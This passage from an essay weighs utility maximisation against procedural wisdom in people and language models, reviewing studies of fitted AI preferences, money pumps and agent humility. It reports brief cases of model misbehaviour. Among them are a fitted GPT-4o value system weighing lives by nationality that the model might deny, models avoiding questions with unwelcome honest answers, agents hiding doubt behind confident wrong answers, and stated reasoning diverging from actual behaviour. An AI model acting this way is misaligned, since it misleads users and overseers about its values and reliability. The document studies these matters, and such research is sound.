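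An agent that maximises expected utility by brute force is easy to design. A short program can try every combination of actions and keep the best, and the same program works in every environment, but it is far too slow to run. Rich and colleagues conclude that the theories of simple procedures have moved the difficulty from the agent to the process that produces the agent.

Rich and colleagues argue that random search is subject to the same limits, so the limits apply even if evolution works by random variation and doesn't aim at anything. This again assumes that randomness doesn't make NP-hard problems tractable.

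Davis makes a related criticism of research on resource rationality in *Rational representations of uncertainty*. Showing that a strategy makes good use of limited resources may explain why people ought to use it, but not how they came to use it. Davis adds that people also have to choose how to represent a problem, and that a procedure that is efficient with one representation may be inefficient with another. Studies that look only for the best procedure under a fixed representation therefore leave out the choice of representation.

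Lieder and Griffiths accept part of this. Their formula assumes that people's heuristics fit the true environment, so they also give a version in which the best heuristic depends on the limited information that experience and evolution have provided. They expect even those heuristics to be imperfect, because the processes that produce them are also limited. They suggest that people use further heuristics to choose among heuristics, and there is some evidence that people can learn to do this. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a model by Lieder and Griffiths in which people learn to choose strategies. The model reproduced how people's choices of strategy change with experience and carry over to new problems.

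As with toolboxes, the proof by Rich and colleagues does not rule out that people improve their procedures through practice. A doctor who tries one, three and five samples over many cases can learn which works best without searching all possible programs, but may never discover the better rule of stopping when two samples agree. Rich and colleagues suspect that evolution only partly shaped people's strategies and left people able to adjust them.

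## Whether AI systems act on the utility functions fitted to them

Some writers on AI expect capable systems to end up maximising expected utility, whatever procedures they start with. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this in the 2000s, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later defended a similar view. They argue that other agents can exploit anyone whose choices are inconsistent. Suppose an AI system prefers funding the well to funding the clinic, the clinic to the library, and the library to the well, and will pay a dollar to switch to an option it prefers. If it starts with the library, someone can sell it the clinic, then the well, then the library again, leaving it where it began but three dollars poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. On this view, a capable system would remove such inconsistencies until its choices met conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and would then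 behave as if it maximised a utility function.

Money pumps are a real problem for language models. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites work by Chadwick and colleagues showing that traders could exploit cycles in the models' preferences. Andrews also cites a study by Tak and colleagues in which language models often violated von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, but did so much less when they reasoned longer before answering. This partly supports the idea that more capable systems are more consistent.

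However, an agent can avoid money pumps without a utility function. Suppose it has no preference between the well and the clinic, and adding a dollar to either doesn't change this. It might swap the well plus a dollar for the clinic, then swap the clinic for the well alone, losing a dollar. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that the agent can avoid this loss by refusing any option it likes less than one it has already turned down. No utility function represents its preferences, because the well and the clinic would need equal utilities, and adding a dollar to one would then make the agent prefer it.

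Another philosopher, Adam Bales, replied in 2023 that behaving like an expected-utility maximiser can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the drawbacks include the computation required, since Camara showed that an agent limited to tractable computation may have to choose between being consistent and achieving its own goals well. If few traders are trying to exploit its inconsistencies, an agent may lose less by keeping them than by doing the computation needed to remove them.

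Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that consistency predicts very little, because even a machine that does nothing maximises some utility function. To predict that an AI system will seek power or resist being switched off, we need further assumptions about what it values. Andrews likewise warns that a system could satisfy every condition of rationality and still have terrible goals. In an experiment Andrews cites, Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods. It averaged more than 0.997 on Afriat's index, compared with 2/3 for the quality-seeking shopper and lower scores than GPT-3.5's for people in comparable experiments. But a model that spent half of every budget on each good would score a perfect 1 without comparing any bundles.

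### How researchers fit the function

Researchers learn which outcomes a model's choices favour by asking it to choose between many pairs of them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B". There are 124,750 possible pairs, so a program selected the ones likely to be most informative.

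A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Mazeika and colleagues therefore treat the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent of the time. A fitting program searches for the averages and variances that best match the recorded answers, and the researchers test them on pairs the program has not used.

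The researchers asked about pairs of outcomes in both orders and combined the answers, because many models favour whichever option comes first. A model that always answers "A" therefore looks indifferent between all outcomes rather than inconsistent.

The fitted functions predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected from random answers. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

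Some of the fitted values were disturbing. The function fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems that increasingly guide their decisions. The evidence that the functions fit is strong, but nearly all of it comes from hypothetical questions, and even the question about the paintings is only about what the model would do.

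### Numbers inside the model

A language model does contain numbers that determine its answers. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. If "A" scores 2, "B" scores 1 and all other tokens are negligible, the model answers "A" with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or 73 per cent, at the standard setting. Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this formula is equivalent to treating the scores as utilities, adding random noise to them and choosing the option with the highest result.

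The proof applies to any model that chooses in this way, including one that always answers "A". As the triviality objection suggests, we learn little from the representation until we know whether the scores depend on the options or only on their labels. Buchanan and Foster tested this by asking twelve models to choose between investments with different average returns and levels of risk. All twelve favoured an investment that was better in both respects, and their preferences rarely formed cycles. But when the two investments were identical, most of the models strongly favoured one label. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the original two also changed how strongly the models favoured one of those two over the other. The order of preference was fairly stable, so this mattered mainly when two investments were almost equally attractive.

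These scores come at the end of the model's processing and don't show how it reached them. Mazeika and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to predict an outcome's fitted utility from part of the model's internal activity while it processed a description of that outcome. A linear probe multiplies each number in that activity by a weight and adds the results. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

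A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. Suppose the lookup adviser's binder also listed in the margin how many households each project would help. An inspector could read off the number for every project, even though the adviser looks only at the name.

Changing a model's internal activity is a better test. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues fitted utilities to choices between tasks made by two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They trained a probe on 4,000 tasks and tested it on another 1,000. Pushing the models' internal activity along the direction defined by the probe's weights changed which tasks they chose. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that a model uses something like the fitted function. It doesn't show whether the model compares the values of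 its options and picks the highest, or whether the same values matter when it isn't choosing between tasks.

### Working for a preferred outcome

If a model's fitted utilities work like goals, it should try harder when success would bring about an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted a utility function to each model's choices in each of four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and adopting political policies. The 28 functions predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in fitting, and the worst predicted 88.9 per cent. As one would expect, saving more members of the same group nearly always had a higher utility.

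The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's piece won. Each model wrote two versions of a piece under prompts that differed only in this outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which version was better without knowing which outcome each version was written for. There were 8,400 such pairs.

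Zhou and Ackerman also compared other prompts to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the differences.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first, ignoring ties | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Outcome the model ranks high | Health project at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
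| Hospital project, with a direct request for effort | Hospital project only | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are world-class" at this task | "You are skilled" at this task | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Preferred outcomes made no reliable difference for any model on any task, while requests for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Requests for effort also made essays 17 words longer on average, compared with 0.3 words for preferred outcomes.

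The win rate was highest, at 57.3 per cent, in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps in utility, but it did not rise steadily with the gap. This suggests that the result was not just due to the rewards being too similar. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference, so they did not simply need more time to consider the reward.

A maximiser might also have a good reason to write equally well to save one cockroach or 60 humans. If effort has no downside for it and saving one cockroach is better than saving none, it should do its best in both cases. But it should then write better for either reward than for no reward. Zhou and Ackerman tested this and found that even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives did not produce better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

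The possibility that the models didn't believe the sponsor's promise is harder to rule out. An agent that thinks a prize is fictional has no reason to work for it, whatever its utilities. The models did poorer work when the stated outcome was harmful, which shows that a stated consequence can affect their writing. But training models not to assist with harm could produce this effect even if they didn't believe the promise.

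Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's consistent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate it in other contexts. This holds for the kinds of work they tested, although the confidence interval does not rule out a small effect, and they did not test the most capable models because of the cost. They also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A fitted function may therefore predict what a model recommends without predicting how well the model performs tasks.

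### Choosing tasks and then doing them

When a language model says it would like a parrot, its answer has no consequence. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave choices a consequence by making 20 models begin the tasks they chose. They use "preference" only for a stable tendency to choose one thing over another. In one experiment, each model chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. In another, it chose which of two questions to answer, mostly real ones from Quora. In a third, it chose between professional tasks from different industries.

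The models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would probably be unwelcome. According to the fitted scores, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise identical one only about 14 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues doubt that developers intended all of these tendencies, since customers often want AI systems to do tedious work.

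Wang and colleagues let the models write about anything they liked, and 84 per cent of the resulting essays were contemplative. They then created questions that would call for similar writing and mixed them with the real questions. Nearly every model chose the created questions more than any other kind. A model's free writing therefore helps predict which questions it chooses to answer, but this doesn't require a utility function, since a model with a strong tendency to produce a certain kind of text might show the same pattern in both situations.

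As in the study by Mazeika and colleagues, more capable models had fewer cycles in their choices. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67. But a model that favours the first option regardless of its content also produces cycles, and weaker models often favoured the first option. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions, but for the professional tasks it was only −0.25 and no longer statistically significant. They reply that cyclic choices are incoherent whatever their cause. This is true, but part of the trend may come from more capable models being less sensitive to the order of the options, rather than having more consistent preferences about the tasks.

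These results are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's. Wang and colleagues measured which tasks models take on when they have a choice, and Zhou and Ackerman measured how well models do a task they have been given. A utility function might describe which tasks a model chooses and be irrelevant to how well it does them.

### Asking the same thing in another way

A function that a model really used should also describe its choices when the question changes. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied medical decisions in which four models could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They asked each model how likely the illness was, and then estimated which utilities would best explain its decisions.

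Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of illness is 0.3, diagnosing illness has an expected loss of 0.7 and ruling it out has an expected loss of 1.2, so the model should defer. If the probability is 0.6, the model should diagnose illness, because the expected loss of doing so is 0.4.

Decisions calculated from the estimated costs matched between 61 and 82 per cent of the models' actual decisions. Some of this agreement is uninformative, because the models almost always deferred in some settings, and a very low cost of deferring easily fits that behaviour. Decisions calculated from the costs that the models reported when asked directly matched much less often, and for one version of GPT-5 only 24 per cent of the time.

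When Yamin and colleagues added a probability of illness to the prompt, the models deferred less, and the costs that best explained their decisions changed. The probability should have changed only what a model believed, not how bad it considered each kind of mistake. The original costs also failed to predict which models and settings would benefit most from knowing the correct probabilities. They better predicted how much a model would improve when told which costs to use, with a correlation of 0.56 between predicted and actual improvement. Yamin and colleagues say their method describes only observable behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it.

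In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge what a user with certain tastes would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $300 for a room priced at $250, and up to $240 for one priced at $200. The first room then offers a surplus of $50 and the second a surplus of $40. If asked what change in the second room's price would make the two equally attractive, the model should answer that the price must fall by $10.

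The models' answers often did not match in this way. Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times and averaged the answers, so random variation was not the main cause. For each model, between 42 and 88 per cent of such comparisons showed a statistically clear mismatch. In 2 to 12.5 per cent of cases, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different options. Even the best-fitting utility function had typical errors of 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. These results show that a model can give orderly answers to one kind of question without having a single set of values that it uses for every kind. They don't show that the models' own preferences are equally unstable, because the models were judging what somebody else wanted.

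*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison using games. The researchers fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then used those preferences to predict the final round of each game, where there was nothing left to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. Their accuracy about the effects on the other player and the environment varied by game and model.

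### How to test whether a model uses the function

To show that a model uses a fitted function, researchers would have to change the values inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes wherever the function applies. They could begin as Gilg and colleagues did, by fitting utilities to one set of choices and finding the internal direction that tracks them. They would then raise the value of one outcome, such as saving giant pandas, without changing the prompt or the model's predictions about what will happen.

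If the model calculates expected utility from these values, raising the value of saving pandas should make it choose that over some outcomes it used to prefer. The value of a 50 per cent chance of saving them should rise by half as much as the value of saving them for certain. The model should also write better when it believes that winning would save pandas, and researchers could test this with Zhou and Ackerman's competitions. Choices unrelated to pandas should stay the same, and a random change of the same size should not produce the effects predicted for pandas. The researchers would have to make their predictions from the original utility function, because fitting a new one after each change could make almost any result look consistent with expected utility.

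If only the answers to "A or B" questions changed, the values would be part of how the model answers such questions, and we would have no reason to call them its goals. If nothing changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the researchers might have changed the wrong part of the model. They could check their method on a model trained to follow a known utility function. Buchanan and Foster trained a version of Llama 3.1 to have a particular attitude to risk, and its choices closely matched that attitude. However, the training only required the right choices, so the model may have learned to produce them without calculating the function.

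A model could pass all of these tests and still make choices that no utility function fits, for example if it used its values in something like Camara's greedy algorithm. Someone who checked only whether the model's choices were consistent would then miss a utility function that the model computes.

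## Whether wisdom lies in the procedure

A utility function may fit every decision an experienced doctor makes, but psychologists who study wisdom now mainly ask how the doctor reaches them. In *Navigating the Unknown*, Grossmann and Weststrate describe how the field has moved from studying rare exemplary people and good outcomes to studying the processes behind sound judgement.

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, give an account of this kind. They define wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, by which they mean problems that analytic techniques such as optimisation don't work on. This is broader than the computer science meaning of "intractable". An earlier draft of the paper lists seven ways a problem can be intractable in this sense. The table adds a medical example of each.

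| Kind of problem | What makes it intractable | Example | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | The values at stake don't fit on one scale | A longer life or a more independent one | Values |
| Transformative | The outcome changes what the chooser wants | An operation that gives a deaf adult hearing | Values |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the outcomes or give them non-arbitrary probabilities | The lifelong effects of an entirely new kind of treatment | Knowledge |
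| Chaotic | Tiny differences at the start lead to very different results | An outbreak that depends on a few chance meetings | Knowledge |
| Non-stationary | The underlying process keeps changing | Bacteria that evolve resistance | Knowledge |
| Out of distribution | The case is far from past experience | A patient unlike any the doctor has seen | Knowledge |
| Computationally explosive | Finding the best response takes too much computation | The best combination of 30 interacting drugs | Computation |

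These problems affect different parts of the expected-utility formula, Σ p(o | a) × u(o). When values conflict or are about to change, it is unclear which u to use. The four problems of knowledge leave the doctor without reliable values of p. Only a computationally explosive problem is hard in the way Camara's menus are, where the agent knows p and u but can't find the best option. A faster computer might find the best combination of drugs, but the doctor would still have to judge how much independence is worth a year of life.

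The definition cannot settle whether wisdom is optimisation, because it excludes the problems that optimisation can solve. Someone who thinks wisdom includes using a standard routine to find Simon's cheapest diet would reject the definition.

### How wise people manage their strategies

Johnson and colleagues divide the abilities that make up wisdom into object-level and metacognitive strategies. Object-level strategies produce a possible answer to a problem. They include heuristics such as "avoid the worst case", stories about what caused a situation and where it may lead, and formal methods such as a risk score. Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones. People need them because even a simple rule requires the right information, because rules often conflict ("look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost"), and because a rule that usually works can give an absurd result.

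Johnson and colleagues give the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague. She first realises that she doesn't understand her patient's symptoms, which they call intellectual humility. She then asks the colleague, who knows more about the patient's history (perspective seeking), and considers whether anything unusual about this patient makes the advice less relevant (context adaptability). Finally, she adopts the colleague's view (epistemic deference). Two further strategies are imagining several ways a situation might unfold and balancing the interests of different people.

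Grossmann and Johnson argue in *Cultivating wisdom through metacognition* that copying wise people or relying on habits often fails when a problem is ill-defined. Daphne's habit of trusting her own expertise would have failed her here.

This account shares a difficulty with the adaptive toolbox. Johnson and colleagues suspect that people learn most object-level strategies from experience, while metacognitive abilities are mainly products of evolution. But the hardness proof by Rich and colleagues covers the mechanism that selects strategies as well as the strategies themselves, so we still need an explanation of how evolution produced a good mechanism.

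Nobody can yet check whether wise metacognition is itself tractable, because Johnson and colleagues describe it in words and list formalising it as an open question. According to the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, the team's next steps include developing computational models of human wisdom.

### Evidence from people

The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, a common measure of wise reasoning, is a questionnaire with 21 items. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* describes the items as covering taking other people's perspectives, expecting change, recognising the limits of one's knowledge, looking for a compromise, and viewing events as an outside observer would. Scores from the same people two years apart had a correlation of 0.48, so the earlier score accounts for about 23 per cent of the variation in the later one. Correlations with other measures of wisdom were only 0.19 to 0.39.

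The modest stability fits the view of Johnson and colleagues that most people are sometimes wise and sometimes foolish. The weak agreement between measures is more of a problem, because it suggests that researchers studying "wisdom" are not all measuring the same thing.

People who score higher on parts of wise reasoning seem to handle disputes better. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024), in *Intellectual humility is reliably associated with constructive responses to conflict*, found that intellectual humility predicted more constructive and less destructive responses with friends and family and at work. Wise reasoning can also increase over time. Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Longitudinal Association Between Mindfulness and Wisdom*, surveyed 719 first-year students in China three times and found that their wisdom scores rose steadily. Because the scores came from questionnaires, some students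 may just have become better at recognising a wise answer. Neither study shows that teaching someone metacognition would improve their decisions.

### Evidence from AI models

Tests of AI models give very different impressions depending on what they grade. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) used a questionnaire to score models on five virtues, and practical wisdom scored highest, averaging 90.4 out of 100. But a model could score well by recognising which answer sounds wise, without being able to tell when a real task calls for caution.

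*MoReBench* (2025) grades written reasoning instead. Fifty-three specialists in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. A language model then checked which criteria each tested model's reasoning met. To check whether the criteria favoured one verdict, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets scored nearly the same on average, 0.53 and 0.55.

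On average, the 14 models met 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful recommendations, but only 48 per cent of those about weighing considerations against one another. Their scores in mathematics and programming did not predict their results. The test covers only the reasoning that a model writes out, though, and for some commercial models the graders saw only a summary of that reasoning. Smaller models often outscored larger ones from the same company, possibly because larger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

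Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, tested something closer to Daphne's situation. They gave AI agents research questions that required many searches and calculations, choosing questions on which the underlying model was confident but wrong. An agent working on such a question is likely to find evidence against its own belief. The researchers measured three things:

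- Identifying: whether the agent noticed a conflict before its final answer, with a penalty for reporting conflicts on control questions.
- Solving: how often an agent that had noticed a conflict followed up with a new search or calculation and then finished properly.
- Escalating: how often a wrong final answer admitted uncertainty.

Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, scored 90 per cent for noticing conflicts on one set of questions. Yet its wrong final answers often came with no mention of doubt. Across the agents and sets of questions, the fitted rate of escalation fell from about 38 per cent where accuracy was low to under 10 per cent where it was high.

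Sun and colleagues then added an instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On one set of questions, the share of wrong answers in which GPT-5 admitted uncertainty rose from 1.6 to 60.7 per cent, while its accuracy fell from 30.1 to 23.2 per cent. GPT-5 could evidently express doubt but rarely did so unprompted, which supports Johnson and colleagues' distinction between having a strategy and knowing when to use it. The result is weaker evidence that the instruction made GPT-5 humbler, because the escalation score counts only wrong answers. An agent that added a disclaimer to everything it wrote would score 100 per cent.

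*CLASH* (2025), a test of dilemmas seen from several people's perspectives, found a similar mismatch within models' reasoning. Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-3.1 often wrote that an action "might be acceptable" and then gave a definite verdict. Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. Researchers can still compare what a model detects with what it includes in its answer to the user.

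### The argument that wise judgement is optimisation

Someone who thinks that wisdom is really optimisation could argue as follows:

1. Wise judgement is systematic. A wise person treats similar cases alike and has reasons for treating others differently.
2. Systematic choices have a representation.
3. Therefore a wise person maximises some utility function.

We can accept the first step. The argument concerns people's wise judgements, which are presumably not random, even if people are wise only some of the time.

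The second step depends on which utility functions we allow. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a polite guest who likes cake but never takes the largest slice. The guest takes 100 grams when offered slices of 100 and 120 grams, but takes 120 grams when offered 100, 120 and 150. The guest chooses systematically, but no function of weight alone can represent these choices, because it would have to rank 120 grams both below and above 100 grams.

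We can represent the guest by letting utility depend on manners too. For example, utility could be the weight of the slice in grams, minus 200 if it is the largest on the plate. This is more informative than assigning 1 to whatever the guest does, since it predicts that a guest offered slices of 100, 120, 150 and 180 grams will take the 150 gram slice. But we had to understand the guest's reasons before we could write the function. The second step is trivially true if we allow any description of the outcomes, but sometimes false if we fix the description in advance. Camara's greedy algorithm shows that a systematic procedure can lack a suitable representation even when it serves its user well.

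The third step uses "maximises" to mean that a person's choices fit a utility function, so it doesn't follow that a wise person computes anything. A utility function over treatments also doesn't describe how a doctor searches for facts, when she stops searching or whether she asks for advice.

A defender could count these activities as options, which a utility function can then cover. Suppose a doctor can ask a colleague who is right 90 per cent of the time. The correct treatment is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking reduces utility by 0.05. Asking then has an expected utility of 0.85, so the doctor should decide alone only if she is more than 85 per cent sure.

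This is a sensible rule, but it works only if the doctor's confidence is accurate. A doctor who feels 95 per cent sure won't ask. If the case is unusual and doctors are right about such cases only 60 per cent of the time, she loses 0.25 on average by deciding alone. A humbler doctor with the same utilities would notice that the case is unusual, become less confident and ask. An ideal expected-utility maximiser would have started with the right confidence, but no real doctor can count on that. Liu proved that working out the probabilities for a single decision can be intractable.

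### An application that neither adviser has seen before

The foundation's two advisers never disagreed in 200 rounds. In round 201, the foundation receives one application to repair a well, which would certainly help 100 households, and another to treat the district's ponds with a new chemical that kills mosquitoes. Neither adviser knows anything about such chemicals.

The calculating adviser guesses that the chemical could help 400 households. Clinics have succeeded about half the time, so the adviser gives the chemical an even chance too. The expected number of households helped is then 200, and the adviser recommends the chemical without mentioning that the 400 and the even chance are both guesses. The lookup adviser finds no line in the binder for this pair of applications, tells the foundation so, and suggests asking someone who has used the chemical.

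Suppose an expert would say that the alternative to repairing the well works one time in ten. Its expected benefit is then 40 households, so the foundation should repair the well. If the expert's fee would otherwise have helped five households, asking the expert and then repairing the well has a net benefit of 95 households, compared with an expected 40 from following the calculating adviser.

The adviser who computes no utilities gives the wiser advice here, but only because a missing line is hard to overlook. That adviser would also want an expert's opinion on two ordinary wells if that pair had never come up. The calculating adviser could do better than either does now by checking, before each sum, whether the estimates come from similar projects, and asking for help when they don't. This check is part of the procedure and doesn't change how much the adviser values helping a household.

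The first 200 rounds couldn't have shown this difference because every application was familiar and the foundation asked only for a name. To find out whether an adviser recognises ignorance, the foundation has to include cases where doubt is warranted and accept "I don't know" as an answer.

### Who decides that a procedure is wise

A better argument for optimisation starts from our comparison of the advisers, where we called one piece of advice wiser because it helped more households. Johnson and colleagues likewise write that metacognition has to "select the best strategy for each situation", and "best" implies a standard. If we can score procedures, the wisest is the one with the highest score, which is how Russell and Subramanian define a bounded-optimal program. We are then using an objective again, but to rank procedures instead of treatments or projects.

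Even a test that ignores verdicts needs such a standard. In *MoReBench*, experts gave each desirable criterion a weight from 1 to 3 and gave faults negative weights. Someone had to decide that noticing one critical consideration, with a weight of 3, earns as much credit as noticing three minor ones, with a weight of 1 each. The total score is in effect a utility function for pieces of reasoning.

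One reply is that a standard can be used to judge a procedure without being part of it. Moral philosophers similarly distinguish between a criterion of right action and a method for making decisions. A utilitarian can believe that the best friendships are those that produce the most happiness, and also that people who constantly calculate that happiness will have worse friendships. Likewise, Russell and Subramanian's letter-sorting machine doesn't need to represent the value of a sorted letter.

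This reply accepts that there is an objective but places wisdom in the procedure, because the procedure is the part the wise person has. The objective can even be intractable, as long as we can try two procedures on a sample of cases and see which does better.

Another reply is that a wise procedure is simply one that succeeds in many settings. *Moral Satisficing* (Gigerenzer, 2010) applies this idea to ethics. "Satisficing" is Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough. Gigerenzer argues that moral behaviour depends largely on simple social heuristics, such as following the default or doing what one's peers do, and not on maximising anything. For example, far more people count as potential organ donors in countries where they must opt out than in countries where they must sign up. People in both may be following the same rule of accepting the default.

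Gigerenzer considers such heuristics good or bad only in relation to an environment. Copying one's peers can make someone generous in one group and cruel in another. This is a plausible account of how people behave, but we need a separate moral standard to judge which behaviour is generous or cruel.

Counting successes also requires both a list of settings and a weight for each. Suppose rule A succeeds in 90 per cent of emergencies and 50 per cent of routine cases, while rule B succeeds in 70 and 80 per cent. If a tenth of cases are emergencies, A succeeds in 54 per cent of all cases and B in 79 per cent. If nine-tenths are emergencies, A succeeds in 86 per cent and B in 71 per cent. The choice between them therefore depends on the weights, and each rule's weighted average is an expected utility in which every success counts as 1. We can do without weights only when one rule is at least as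 good as the other in every setting.

### When values cannot be ranked

The defender of optimisation also assumes that the standard ranks every pair of procedures or outcomes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this, and give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person might not prefer either option to the other, yet not consider them equally good.

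One proposal describes human decisions in three stages: evaluate, commensurate, then decide. In the first stage, the person judges the options separately by each value that matters. In the second, they combine these judgements into an overall ranking where they can justify one, and leave options unranked where they can't. In the third, they choose an action using this ranking, which may be incomplete.

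Suppose a patient has three possible treatments.

| Treatment | Expected years of life | Comfort (0–10) | Years + comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| New drug | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Old drug | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The evaluation stage ranks the treatments once by years and once by comfort. Both rankings put the new drug above the old one, so commensuration does too. It may leave surgery and the new drug unranked against each other, because surgery offers more years and the new drug more comfort. If the patient says she wants to see her granddaughter finish school in five years, the doctor has a reason to rank surgery first for her. The sum in the last column ranks the new drug first in every case and doesn't record why a year of life should be worth exactly one point of comfort.

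If a doctor must choose between two treatments and has no reason to favour either, her choice is poor evidence of what she would do next time, even though an observer could treat it as a preference. Similarly, one way of breaking bad news may be more honest and another kinder, and there may be no fact about which procedure is wiser. But many other ways are clearly worse than both, so a standard that doesn't rank every pair of procedures can still rule out many of them.

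Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer the three stages as a description of people, not as a design for AI systems. In their model, judgement happens in steps that a utility function merges into one number. But the model takes the options and values as given, so it doesn't explain how the doctor realises that she has forgotten to ask what the patient wants. Explaining that requires something like the metacognition Johnson and colleagues describe.

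### What an AI designer would do differently

Each of these views gives the designer of an AI system a different job.

| View of wisdom | What to specify | What to train | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising a utility function | The value of each outcome | Choices that bring about valuable outcomes | Whether choices score highly and are consistent |
| Managing strategies (Johnson and colleagues) | When to use, question or abandon a strategy | The right strategy together with the right answer | Reasoning and behaviour in unfamiliar cases |
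| Using rules that fit their environment (Gigerenzer) | Simple rules and the settings they suit | Recognition of those settings | Success on new cases inside and outside them |
| Respecting values that can't always be ranked (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | Norms for the system's role, agreed with the people affected | An understanding of ideas such as helpfulness | Whether the system leaves open choices to its users |

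Johnson and colleagues worry that training that rewards only outputs might produce a system that often makes the decisions a wise person would make but lacks the metacognition behind them. They suggest training a model first to recognise when a strategy such as humility is appropriate, and then to carry it out. Alternatively, developers could ask a model for both a strategy and an answer, and reward it only if both are right.

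Rewarding a model for the strategy it states has a weakness, which Johnson and colleagues partly acknowledge by citing evidence that models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers. A model could learn to write "I may be wrong about this" in the right places and then act as if it were certain. Testers therefore need to look at behaviour too. They could give an agent two versions of a task, one with conflicting evidence and one without, and see whether it investigates further and reports its doubts only when the evidence conflicts.

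Sun and colleagues recommend giving agents an explicit option to abstain or refer a question to the user, and no longer scoring a confident mistake as highly as an admission of uncertainty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer also earns 0, the agent should always guess. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the agent should guess only when it is more than 75 per cent sure, because the expected score at 75 per cent is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. A designer who thinks that wisdom lies in the procedure may therefore still use a utility function to train the agent. The agent has to learn how sure it is of its answers, but it doesn't have to compute the function.

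Other proposals concern what a system does before it answers. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) treats wisdom as a way of governing optimisation, and would have a system check whether an action can be undone before it deletes, publishes or sends anything. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models recognise, without a hint, what kind of problem a professional situation involves, using 223 tasks from practitioners in fields such as company acquisitions. A model that passes only when the prompt names the problem would lack this skill, even if it could solve the problem once told what it was.

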